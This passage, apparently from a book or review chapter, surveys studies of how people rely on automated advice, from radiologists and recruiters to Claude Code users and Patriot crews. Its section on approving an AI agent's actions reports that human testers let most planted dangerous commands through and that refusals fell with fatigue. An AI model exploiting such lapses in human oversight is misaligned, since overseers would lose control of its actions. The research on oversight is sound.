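Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In their experiment, which Martin later reanalysed, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. They estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with an aid's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The aid used only the X-ray.

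"Accuracy" means agreement with the average judgement of five expert radiologists, as in Martin's analysis. The main results also held under several other definitions, including one limited to clear-cut cases.

The researchers measured performance by the chance that a randomly chosen case with an abnormality gets a higher probability than one without it. The aid scored 0.85, better than 78 percent of the radiologists, and a statistical combination of its estimates with the radiologists' own would have scored 0.88. Yet access to the aid did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy on the two main findings. Martin's average gain of half a point covered more findings. Seeing the aid's estimates did influence the radiologists, moving their own about 18 percent closer to the aid's. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

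The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with the aid when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when its estimate was intermediate. Extra information cannot, on average, harm someone who uses it correctly, so the radiologists must have combined it wrongly with what they already knew.

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to cases that the same radiologist had read with and without the aid:

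log-odds with the aid = b × evidence from the aid + d × log-odds without the aid

The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)]. For someone who combines the aid's evidence with their own perfectly, b and d both equal 1, and they count only the part of the aid's evidence that is new to them. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. Radiologists in that version treated the aid's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

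Suppose 10 percent of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist puts the chance for one patient at 10 percent, and the aid then puts it at 30 percent. If the aid's evidence is entirely new, the radiologist should move to 30 percent. If the aid is responding to a faint shadow that the radiologist has already considered and dismissed, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. With the fitted weights, the radiologist moves to 17 percent either way, which is too little in the first case and too much in the second.

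The radiologists showed the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues modelled, and they also gave the aid too little weight in general. Telling them to trust it more would have fixed only the second error.

A low opinion of the aid does not obviously explain the result. The radiologists had read how it compared with other radiologists and had seen its output for 50 patients, and only 16 percent said afterwards that it was inaccurate. The chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the aid worked. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. The radiologists also varied a good deal, and 48 percent of them improved with the aid.

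Fact-checkers seem to make a different mistake from radiologists. In an interview by Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Alex Moehring describes a related experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overruled an aid that gave a statement a 95 percent chance of being true. They mainly erred by overrating their own information. The radiologists judged their own evidence roughly correctly but neglected the aid's, which Moehring attributes to their long practice at reading X-rays.

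Agarwal and colleagues also calculated whether the aid, a radiologist or both should decide each case, given the cost of a radiologist's time. For one common type of abnormality, the aid should decide almost all cases if a miss costs less than about $100. Even if a miss is extremely costly, a radiologist should be involved in only about half the cases, and usually without seeing the aid's estimate. The calculation considers one abnormality at a time and leaves out legal liability, so hospitals cannot yet use it as a plan for assigning cases.

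### Recruiters with a better and a worse aid

Employers often worry about the opposite problem, that a good aid will make people stop thinking. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters, paid their usual hourly rates, each screened 44 job applications for mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

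Recruiters worked alone or with an aid that was right about 75 percent, 85 percent or more than 99 percent of the time. The instructions stated the aid's accuracy. Recruiters got feedback on the first 12 applications. The results cover the other 32 and include only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

| Accuracy of the aid | Correct decisions | Followed the aid | Time per application |
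|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 72.3% | – | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85 percent aid "fell asleep at the wheel" and so made worse decisions than those with the weaker one. But they spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no aid, so it would be more accurate to say that the weaker aid made people slow down. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure that included the recruiters' confidence, the weaker aid's advantage was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

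Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. They described the better aid as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the other as performing "well" with "some" mistakes, which may have affected how closely people checked. Judged by accuracy, recruiters with the better aid followed it too little, since Collins notes that they were right about 74 percent of the time and would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had copied it.

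The figures for following the aid are also puzzling. If "following" means giving the same yes-or-no answer, the averages imply that recruiters with the 75 percent aid caught about 95 percent of its errors but rejected almost a third of its correct answers. That is hard to believe of people who were wrong 28 percent of the time on their own.

Dell'Acqua's theory is that people check an aid's answer only when they doubt it enough to make checking worth the effort. They doubt a more accurate aid less, so they check it less, and their final decisions can get worse. In the model, however, checking always reveals the right answer. That may be nearly true for a driver who only has to look up to see an obstacle, but it isn't for a recruiter guessing someone's mathematical ability from a CV. People are sensible to skip checking when it is less reliable than the aid.

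Recruiters can also misjudge a system before using it. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews increased job offers by 12 percent, although professional recruiters had not expected them to do better.

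### Call workers and a faulty risk score

Researchers can seldom tell whether people were right to override a system in real use. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines this question using a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a statistical tool also gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

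The fault made some database queries return zero when they should have found records, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

This is encouraging, but it does not show that workers noticed the errors. They had heard the call and could look up the same records. A worker who paid no attention to the score would also tend to agree with it more often when it was correct, because a correct score reflects the same facts the worker had. The tool did have some influence, since workers' decisions changed after the county introduced it, but some of the apparent error detection may have been independent judgement.

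A score is "wrong" here if it differs from what the tool should have displayed, and most wrong scores differed only slightly. This definition doesn't take into account what later happened to the child, and even a correctly calculated score can be a bad prediction. Workers also had legitimate reasons to depart from a correct score, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

The evidence on judges is less reassuring. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' review of earlier research, many people expected risk scores to reduce the number of defendants jailed before trial. Later studies found no effect or a much smaller one than expected, largely because judges differed so much in how often they followed the scores. One study found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, where human error had made some sentencing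 recommendations wrong, judges were more likely to accept a mistakenly light sentence for a violent offence than one that was too harsh. These judges may have been following their own views on punishment rather than detecting errors.

### Why an override rate says so little

Organisations often record how frequently staff override a system because this is easy to count, but the override rate does not show whether the overrides improve accuracy. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations from a tool that is right 85 percent of the time, and each overrides 100 of them, or 10 percent. In the first office, 80 of the overrides correct an error, and final accuracy rises to 91 percent. In the second, only 15 do, the number expected if staff chose at random, and accuracy falls to 78 percent.

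A very low override rate could likewise mean either that people accept every recommendation without checking it or that the system is rarely wrong. To tell the difference, an organisation has to know which recommendations were wrong, either by following up the outcomes or by planting some errors.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands and change files on a user's computer, and for a long time it asked for permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the 97 percent figure as a sign that many people approve requests out of habit. Its engineers call this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

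The approval rate alone cannot show that. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of them. A reviewer may also reject a plan in order to improve it, so the two rates measure different kinds of decision.

Anthropic also ran a much more informative test, in which it paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. An automatic checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught six that the checker missed, so adding their judgement to the checker's would have raised the share of commands stopped by about half a percentage point. Early in a session, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they refused about 5 percent.

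The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer with a real project. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the results when it announced that the automatic checker would replace most permission requests. But a refusal rate of 13.6 percent is so low that even much more careful users might miss many dangerous commands.

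Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier Anthropic report, compared people who had used Claude Code for different numbers of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, a website of notes on AI, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5 to about 9 percent.

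The two trends are compatible because someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing the next request, while someone who lets it run has to interrupt it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as interrupting more often when something looks unusual. This could be a better use of their attention than reading every command, but the data do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

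The figures also do not show that trust increased. Anthropic acknowledges that some users may have changed the default settings to suit their preferences as they got to know the product. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would make the experienced group look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

### What signallers understand

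Rail signallers in Britain have worked with automation for decades. On parts of the network, a system called Automatic Route Setting sets train routes from the timetable and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signallers watch it and can set a route themselves before it acts.

Researchers observed 21 signallers, each with at least five years' experience of the system, for 90 minutes at a time and noted every five seconds what they were doing. Even at the same workstation and time of day, signallers behaved very differently. Across all the observations, they spent 1 to 19 percent of their time intervening and 4 to 66 percent on things unrelated to signalling.

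The signallers also rated 19 statements about the system. Those who intervened least agreed more strongly than those who intervened most that they trusted it, understood how it worked and understood why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ significantly in their views of its competence. Nearly everyone agreed that the system worked well on a normal day and poorly during disruption. In laboratory studies, a system's performance is usually the strongest influence on trust. These signallers already knew how well the system performed, so the differences in their trust may have come from how well they understood it.

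The evidence is weak because the comparisons involved only 19 people. The researchers compared answers to 19 statements across three kinds of behaviour, making 57 comparisons, and found nine significant results, where chance alone would produce about three. The direction of cause is also unclear. Signallers who understand the system may see fewer reasons to intervene, or those who rarely intervene may have had fewer unpleasant surprises that challenged their understanding. Nobody assessed whether the interventions were good ones, so the signallers who left the system alone were not necessarily better calibrated.

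### What people want to delegate

Surveys show that people keep tasks for reasons besides doubting an aid's ability. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults who had used AI about 45 possible uses of AI agents. Each person considered one randomly chosen use from each of nine areas of life. They were most willing to delegate communication and travel tasks, and less willing to delegate tasks involving their health or job.

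People who trusted the agent more wanted more automation, as did people who had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. Those who thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling wanted less of it. Privacy worries made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for other factors. In their own words, many respondents said an agent could do much of the work as long as a person stayed involved or had the final say.

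Wheeler and colleagues also describe an earlier survey by Yijia Shao and colleagues, which covered 844 work tasks in 104 occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary.

Calling this difference under-reliance would be a mistake, because a person who enjoys writing to friends may know that an AI agent could do it faster. These preferences also concern imagined situations, and people who say they want to make the final decision may still approve 97 percent of what an agent proposes.

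### Two accidents

Accident investigators can examine one case in far more detail than a survey or experiment allows. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew. Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

The British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew believed the classification and fired in self-defence. According to the board, the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system.

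The crew had little information that could have changed their minds. The criteria for classifying missiles were very broad and did not focus on the weapons Iraq was likely to have, and the crew's training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The Tornado did not respond to the signal that should have identified it as friendly, probably because of a fault. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about other aircraft in the area. They had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

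The crew had the authority to fire or hold fire without asking headquarters. In principle, this let them correct the system's errors, but most of the information they used to check its classification came from the same system.

In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic and better suited to heavy missile attacks than to the 2003 Iraq war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in that war, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Missiles were rare, like bombs in baggage, so even a crew that knew the system's test accuracy could have greatly overestimated the chance that a particular warning was true.

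In July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The pilot flying the Boeing 777 believed that the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, would keep the plane from flying too slowly, as it normally does. But he had selected an unsuitable autopilot mode during the descent and then pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which stopped the autothrottle from controlling the speed. The plane slowed to about 103 knots, when it should have been flying at 137.

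The crew could have known this from the cockpit instruments, which displayed the speed and the autothrottle's state. In its 2014 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew for failing to monitor the speed, but also found that Boeing's documentation and the airline's training had not explained the system well enough. In Lee and See's terms, the pilot's trust lacked functional specificity, because it was reasonable for the autothrottle in general but wrong for this mode.

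Authority on the flight deck was also divided. The pilot at the controls was an experienced captain still learning to fly the 777, while an instructor was in command and responsible for monitoring the approach. The trainee later told investigators that it had been hard to call off the landing because that decision normally belonged to the instructor. The instructor tried to climb away too late. Even if the trainee had realised sooner that the autothrottle was not working as expected, hesitation about calling off the landing might have delayed the response.

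### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigators know the outcome, so a warning that was one of dozens at the time can look obvious to them. They also have to infer what the crew believed from recordings and interviews, and a crew facing blame may not remember or describe their beliefs accurately.

A more basic problem is that nobody writes a report when trust in a system works out well. Investigators therefore cannot say how much trust contributed to accidents unless they also know how often crews trusted the same system on uneventful flights. Suppose crews trusted the automation completely in 90 of 100 accidents. If 95 percent of all crews trust it completely, those crews have a lower accident rate than the others, even though they had most of the accidents.

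Accident reports are better at showing how an error can happen than how often it does. The Patriot and Asiana investigations identified specific gaps in the crews' knowledge and skills, and those gaps were real even if most crews with the same gaps never had an accident.

### How the pressures of work change reliance

Some of these results closely match the laboratory evidence. The radiologists and fact-checkers gave too little weight to an accurate aid, as did the participants in Berger and colleagues' datasets. Testers approving one command after another accepted nearly everything, much as people without an answer of their own accepted a chatbot's false claims about films.

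De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the kind of task matters. Researchers have mostly found that people rely too much on automated advice when the answer is checkable in principle, as in diagnosing a fault, and are reluctant to rely on it when predicting the future. The radiologists do not fit this pattern, because they underweighted the aid when making diagnoses. Whether people have already formed their own view may matter more, though no study here has compared the two explanations directly.

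Incentives at work are harder to reproduce. A $120 bonus did not change how the radiologists used the aid, but a bonus is very different from the risk of a lawsuit. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether radiologists always report the higher of their own probability and the aid's. This rule fitted badly, because the radiologists also lowered their estimates when the aid gave a very low probability that anything was wrong. Fear of liability might still lead radiologists to accept an aid's warnings and ignore its reassurance, since those in the study were reading old cases and no patient could sue them.

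An employer's rules can also make it easier to wrongly accept advice than to wrongly reject it. A call worker in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to reject the highest scores but not to accept them. A worker who slightly doubted such a score might have followed it to avoid the extra step, and the records would look the same as if the worker had trusted it.

Workload affects whether people have time to judge an aid. The Patriot crew had about a minute, and the testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as requests accumulated. The signallers had more freedom to decide when to pay attention. Some spent much of their time chatting or reading on a quiet afternoon, but none left the workstation for as long as three minutes.

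## Tests of remedies: displays, explanations, feedback and training

Designers have tried many ways to help people judge advice better. They can show how confident the aid is, explain how it reached its answer, or make people think before accepting a suggestion. These methods mostly aim to help with the case at hand. Designers can also give people feedback on their results, which can correct their view of their own ability or the aid's.

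A remedy can raise accuracy by making people follow a good aid more often, even if their judgement of its advice has not improved. To find out whether people have become better at telling correct advice from wrong, researchers have to measure how often they follow each kind.

### More agreement or better judgement

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, gave 240 people advice from a language model, GPT-5.1, and asked them whether the asking prices in online used-car listings were reasonable. The model had assessed each car from its photographs alone, from its specifications alone, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined assessment, and some also saw the two separate assessments, a written explanation, or both. The advice was right for 75 percent of the cars, judging by the opinions of three automotive experts.

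| What people saw | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Verdict and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Verdict and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All of these | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

People who saw everything made correct decisions 5 percentage points more often than people who saw only the verdict. Most of the change was a greater tendency to agree with the aid (c fell from −0.31 to −0.56), as the ability to tell right advice from wrong improved only slightly (d′ rose from about 0.31 to 0.38). If the aid had been right half the time, the same rates of accepting right and wrong advice would have produced 55.8 percent correct decisions in the verdict-only group and 56.4 percent in the group that saw everything. All four groups would have made more correct decisions by following the aid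 every time.

Seeing the separate assessments made people more willing to accept the verdict, but only when the two agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the verdict was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Participants couldn't have known that, and in ordinary use agreement between two sources is often a sign that they are right. More worryingly, people who could see the two assessments disagree were no better at catching errors.

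### Showing how confident the aid is

Most aids are more accurate on some cases than on others, and a confidence display can show people which cases the aid is likely to get right. For this to work, the displayed confidence has to match the aid's real accuracy. People also need to know whether their own knowledge adds anything when the aid's confidence is low.

In the worked example, the screener is right about 70 percent of bags and the software about 85 percent. Suppose the software marks a quarter of the bags "low confidence". The screener decides those bags alone and follows the software on the rest.

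| Low-confidence bags | Other bags | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Software 55% right, screener 70% | Software 95% right, screener 70% | 88.8% |
| Software 55% right, screener 50% | Software 95% right, screener 77% | 83.8% |
| Software 85% right, screener 70% | Software 85% right, screener 70% | 81.3% |

Following the software on every bag would give 85 percent accuracy in all three situations. The labels help in the top row. In the middle row, the screener and the software find the same bags hard, so the screener should follow the software even when its confidence is low. In the bottom row, the labels are unrelated to the software's accuracy, and acting on them makes the screener's decisions worse.

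When a person and an aid use independent evidence to choose between two equally likely answers, the person should overrule the aid only if their confidence is higher than the aid's. Someone who is 70 percent sure should overrule advice given with 60 percent confidence and accept opposing advice given with 80 percent confidence. This works only if both figures are well calibrated. Most people in Caplin and colleagues' face experiment were overconfident, so they would overrule the aid too often even with a perfect display.

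Spain and Bliss reported an early test in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009). They showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then gave a 25, 50 or 75 percent chance that the image contained an enemy target, and these figures were accurate. They described the aid to some students as highly advanced and to others as obsolete.

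With clear images, students reported a target 34, 52 and 77 percent of the time as the aid's confidence figure rose. False alarms, where they reported a target in an empty image, also rose, from 26 to 40 and then 63 percent. Spain and Bliss count the extra false alarms as a drawback of showing confidence, but a person who used the figures well would also produce more of them. If three quarters of images contain a target and a person can tell little from a glance at the image, the best policy is to report a target nearly every time.

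The effect of the aid's description is harder to defend. When images were unclear and the aid gave a 50 percent chance of a target, students with the "expert" aid reported a target 66 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for students with the "novice" aid. The description gave students no information about the image, and a 50 percent chance is no reason to answer either way, whatever system it comes from.

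A larger experiment at the University of Western Australia, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), found that people used confidence information but did not benefit from it. In 200 missions, 131 students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send, with advice from an aid that was right 75 percent of the time. About half of them also saw each piece of advice labelled "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that advice with these labels was right 90 and 60 percent of the time, respectively.

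These students used the advice no more accurately overall than those who saw no labels. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they accepted less of its advice, both correct and wrong, took longer and reported a higher workload. The labels shifted response bias (c) but made no significant difference to sensitivity (d′). Advice that is right 60 percent of the time is still worth following for someone with no better idea, so being more sceptical helps only if people can find a reason to reject it.

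*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts this with a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, in which pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many said they rejected all low-confidence advice. This rule worked well without further information about the case because such advice was right only 25 percent of the time.

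Graded alarms, which might report a value as "ok", "potentially too high" or "too high", have also led to better decisions than simple on-off alarms. People in those experiments were doing another task at the same time, and may have relied more on the grading because they had less time to check for themselves.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 56 students used an aid to steer a simulated ship clear of collisions. Half of them saw how confident the aid was. Those students followed 76.2 percent of its correct turn recommendations and 60.6 percent of its wrong ones, compared with 74.5 and 51.3 percent among students who did not see its confidence. Neither difference was statistically significant.

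The aid displayed 75 to 80 percent confidence on easy problems, where it was always right, and 65 to 69 percent on the hardest, where it was right 59 percent of the time. These figures had poor resolution, in Lee and See's terms, so a student who believed them would have greatly underestimated how much worse the aid was at hard problems. Students may also have noticed the difficulty themselves, since the two groups together followed 81 percent of recommendations on easy problems and 64 percent on the hardest.

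### Showing how the aid works

A display of the aid's calculations worked better in the University of Western Australia experiment. The best vehicle for a mission depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, and on conditions such as rain. In half of the missions, students saw charts showing how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. The aid's errors came from missing a condition or miscalculating its effect, so students could find them by comparing the charts with the map.

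With the charts, students accepted more correct advice and rejected about as much wrong advice as before. Their d′ rose, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid. They made correct decisions faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the aid more.

The students' discrimination improved even though they rejected no more of the aid's errors. Suppose a student accepts 75 percent of correct advice and rejects 70 percent of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 1.20. If the student starts accepting 85 percent of correct advice and still rejects 70 percent of wrong advice, d′ rises to 1.56. Had d′ risen that much with no change in the student's leaning towards the aid (c), the student would accept about 80 percent of correct advice and reject about 76 percent of wrong advice. The stronger leaning therefore hides an improved ability to catch errors. If the aid is right 75 percent of the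 time, the stronger leaning also raises accuracy slightly, from the 79.3 percent expected with no change in c to 81.3 percent, but it would not be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful.

A later experiment from the same university, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), combined a detailed display with warnings about misplaced trust. When participants' trust was inappropriate, they saw a message to take their time and check the display carefully. The detailed display again improved their use of the advice, but the warnings did not. One likely reason is that people can't tell from a general warning about trust which recommendation to doubt. Training drone crews to expect failures had a similarly limited effect.

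Designers can also explain an aid's rules before people start using it. In another experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, 72 students learned that the ship aid considered safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation, which normally require a ship to turn right and pass behind the other. The aid sometimes recommended turning left anyway. Students followed 61 percent of its correct recommendations to turn left. The researchers compare this with 48 percent in an earlier study, whose aid did not consider the rules.

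This is weak evidence that the explanation helped, because the earlier study had different participants and a different aid. The paper elsewhere gives the earlier figure as 63 percent, which would mean no improvement. In the new experiment, students followed 72 percent of correct turn recommendations and 68 percent of wrong ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

The charts in the vehicle experiment showed the calculation that produced the advice, including any mistakes. Many systems lack this advantage. A language model's written explanation, for example, may be a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, with no sign of where the error came from.

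### Written explanations

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing, and on logic questions from a US law school admission test. Each student solved ten problems with an aid that was right on six of them. Some saw an explanation of the aid's answer, and others saw the probability it gave to each option.

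| Problem and type of help | Accepted correct advice | Found the right answer when the aid was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: aid's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic: human expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
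| Logic: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students given explanations recovered from 13 of 80 errors by the aid, compared with 30 of 80 for students given probabilities. Each group had only 20 students, and differences in recovery between the types of help were not statistically significant overall (p = .055). The first version of the paper, from April 2026, said explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from errors. A revised version, with a new title, says that probabilities had the highest observed recovery on the puzzles and that no type of help was best for everything.

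The logic questions gave the opposite result. Students with the language model's explanations accepted the most correct advice and recovered from the most errors, as one would expect if explanations helped them tell good advice from bad. The paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and overall accuracy on these questions. One of the two is probably a mistake, so it is hard to say how firm the recovery result is.

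The type of problem may explain the contrast. A reader can check a verbal argument against a verbal question line by line, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. Cohen and colleagues note that the aids, the explanations and the probabilities also differed between the two experiments. On the logic questions, the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Such uncalibrated probabilities don't help, which may be why students who saw them did no better on those questions than students who saw only the answer.

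Another of their experiments separated the effect of an answer from that of its explanation. 27 students worked on puzzles alone, then saw the aid's answer, and then saw an explanation or a heat map of the parts of the picture that had most influenced the answer. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 percent to 49.8 percent after they saw the answer and was 48.8 percent after the explanation or heat map. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation or heat map. Students who feel surer without being more accurate may be less inclined to check an answer.

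The researchers also calculated how often a rule based on the aid's probabilities would have given the right answer. The rule used the aid's answer when its top option was much more probable than the next, and the student's answer otherwise. It would have been right 69.5 percent of the time, more often than any group of students. Students would not have needed to interpret the probabilities themselves, but the researchers worked out the rule from answers they had already collected, so it still needs a test with new participants.

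Showing people several possible answers might encourage them to compare instead of simply agreeing. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this by showing people a model's top two answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. This help made people much more accurate when the model's answer was right, but not when it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers showed less sign of over-reliance. However, they also missed a lot of useful advice, and were 25.1 percentage points less accurate on the questions the model had right.

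### Giving people the facts

People may check advice better if they know the situation it applies to. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), participants played a mission commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. Everyone saw charts of the planned landing, made a decision, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their mind. Before the charts, some participants also saw the positions of satellites, the weather and the craft's angle of entry into the atmosphere. Some of this group had to answer questions about what they saw.

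In one of the two experiments, the aid was right 60 percent of the time and failed in particular weather. People with the background information agreed with its wrong recommendations significantly less often. They also tended to accept more of its correct ones, so the information seems to have helped them tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. They reported more effort and mental demand, but their trust in the aid's capabilities did not change significantly.

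In the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, the comparison group never saw the weather, so it had no way to recognise the conditions in which the aid failed. The result is evidence for giving people the facts they need to check advice. It doesn't show whether people should see those facts before or after the recommendation, although the researchers describe their method as changing the order in which people see information.

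### Feedback on results

Feedback should help people learn how good they are, how good the aid is and which of the two is better. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested this with 80 students who sorted simulated products, half of them faulty, into faulty and intact ones. Working alone, the students had a d′ of about 1.79, equivalent to 81 percent correct for someone who favours neither answer. They then worked with an alarm that was right either 90 percent of the time (d′ = 2.6) or 70 percent of the time (d′ = 1.05).

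All the students practised with feedback. In the main task, half of them continued to learn after each decision whether they had been right.

| Alarm | Joint d′ without feedback | Joint d′ with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the students | 2.00 | 2.48 |
| Worse than the students | 1.60 | 1.61 |

These d′ values measure how well a student and an alarm together told faulty products from intact ones, not how well the student told correct alarms from wrong ones. Students with feedback followed the alarms more, and this increase did not differ significantly between alarms. Following a good alarm more closely raises the joint d′ even if the student does so without learning which of its warnings are correct. Students with feedback and the better alarm still did slightly worse than that alarm alone.

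Students with the worse alarm did less well than they had alone, whether or not they got feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer say the students should have ignored it. But if the alarm's errors were independent of the user's, a user who gave it the ideal weight could have gained a little, getting about 84 percent correct instead of 81. That weight is small, and feedback on whether a decision was right gives little indication of what it should be.

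Students who received feedback were more confident in their decisions than those who didn't, but they trusted the alarms no more. With the better alarm, average confidence was 4.0 on a five-point scale with feedback and 3.2 without it. The researchers had expected feedback to work by lowering students' self-confidence or raising their trust in the alarm. The confidence ratings covered decisions made with the alarm's help, so they don't show that students thought more highly of their own ability.

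Students' confidence when working alone did not predict how much they later followed the alarm. This counts against the rule that people choose by comparing trust with self-confidence, though single ratings on two five-point scales are a crude measure. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat the task as teamwork, so they feel they should contribute something themselves and also give the alarm's advice some weight. If they are right, even people who knew both abilities perfectly would also need to know which decisions are their responsibility.

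The content of the feedback may also matter. Continuous comparisons of a person's performance with the aid's, like those that ended under-reliance in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiment, save people from keeping both scores in their heads. With feedback on each answer, as in Holland and Neyedli's colour task, people still have to keep track of both scores themselves.

Other feedback focuses on how people judge themselves. In an experiment with 704 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* tested feedback meant to make people think about their own thinking while they used a language model. Participants later predicted their score on a six-question final test. Those who received the feedback underestimated their score by an average of 0.60 questions, compared with 0.53 for those who used the model without feedback and 0.93 for those who had no AI.

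These differences were not statistically significant. People with feedback delegated less of their thinking to the model, but they were no better at knowing which of their answers were right. People can therefore change how much they use an aid without getting better at judging their own accuracy.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts people's habit of accepting an answer quickly. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an influential study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, tested three such features before chatbots became common. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated aid that was right 75 percent of the time. The forcing functions made some participants wait for the aid's suggestion, answer before seeing it, or ask to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and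 an explanation immediately.

| Choosing the right ingredient | No aid | Immediate suggestion | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the aid got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

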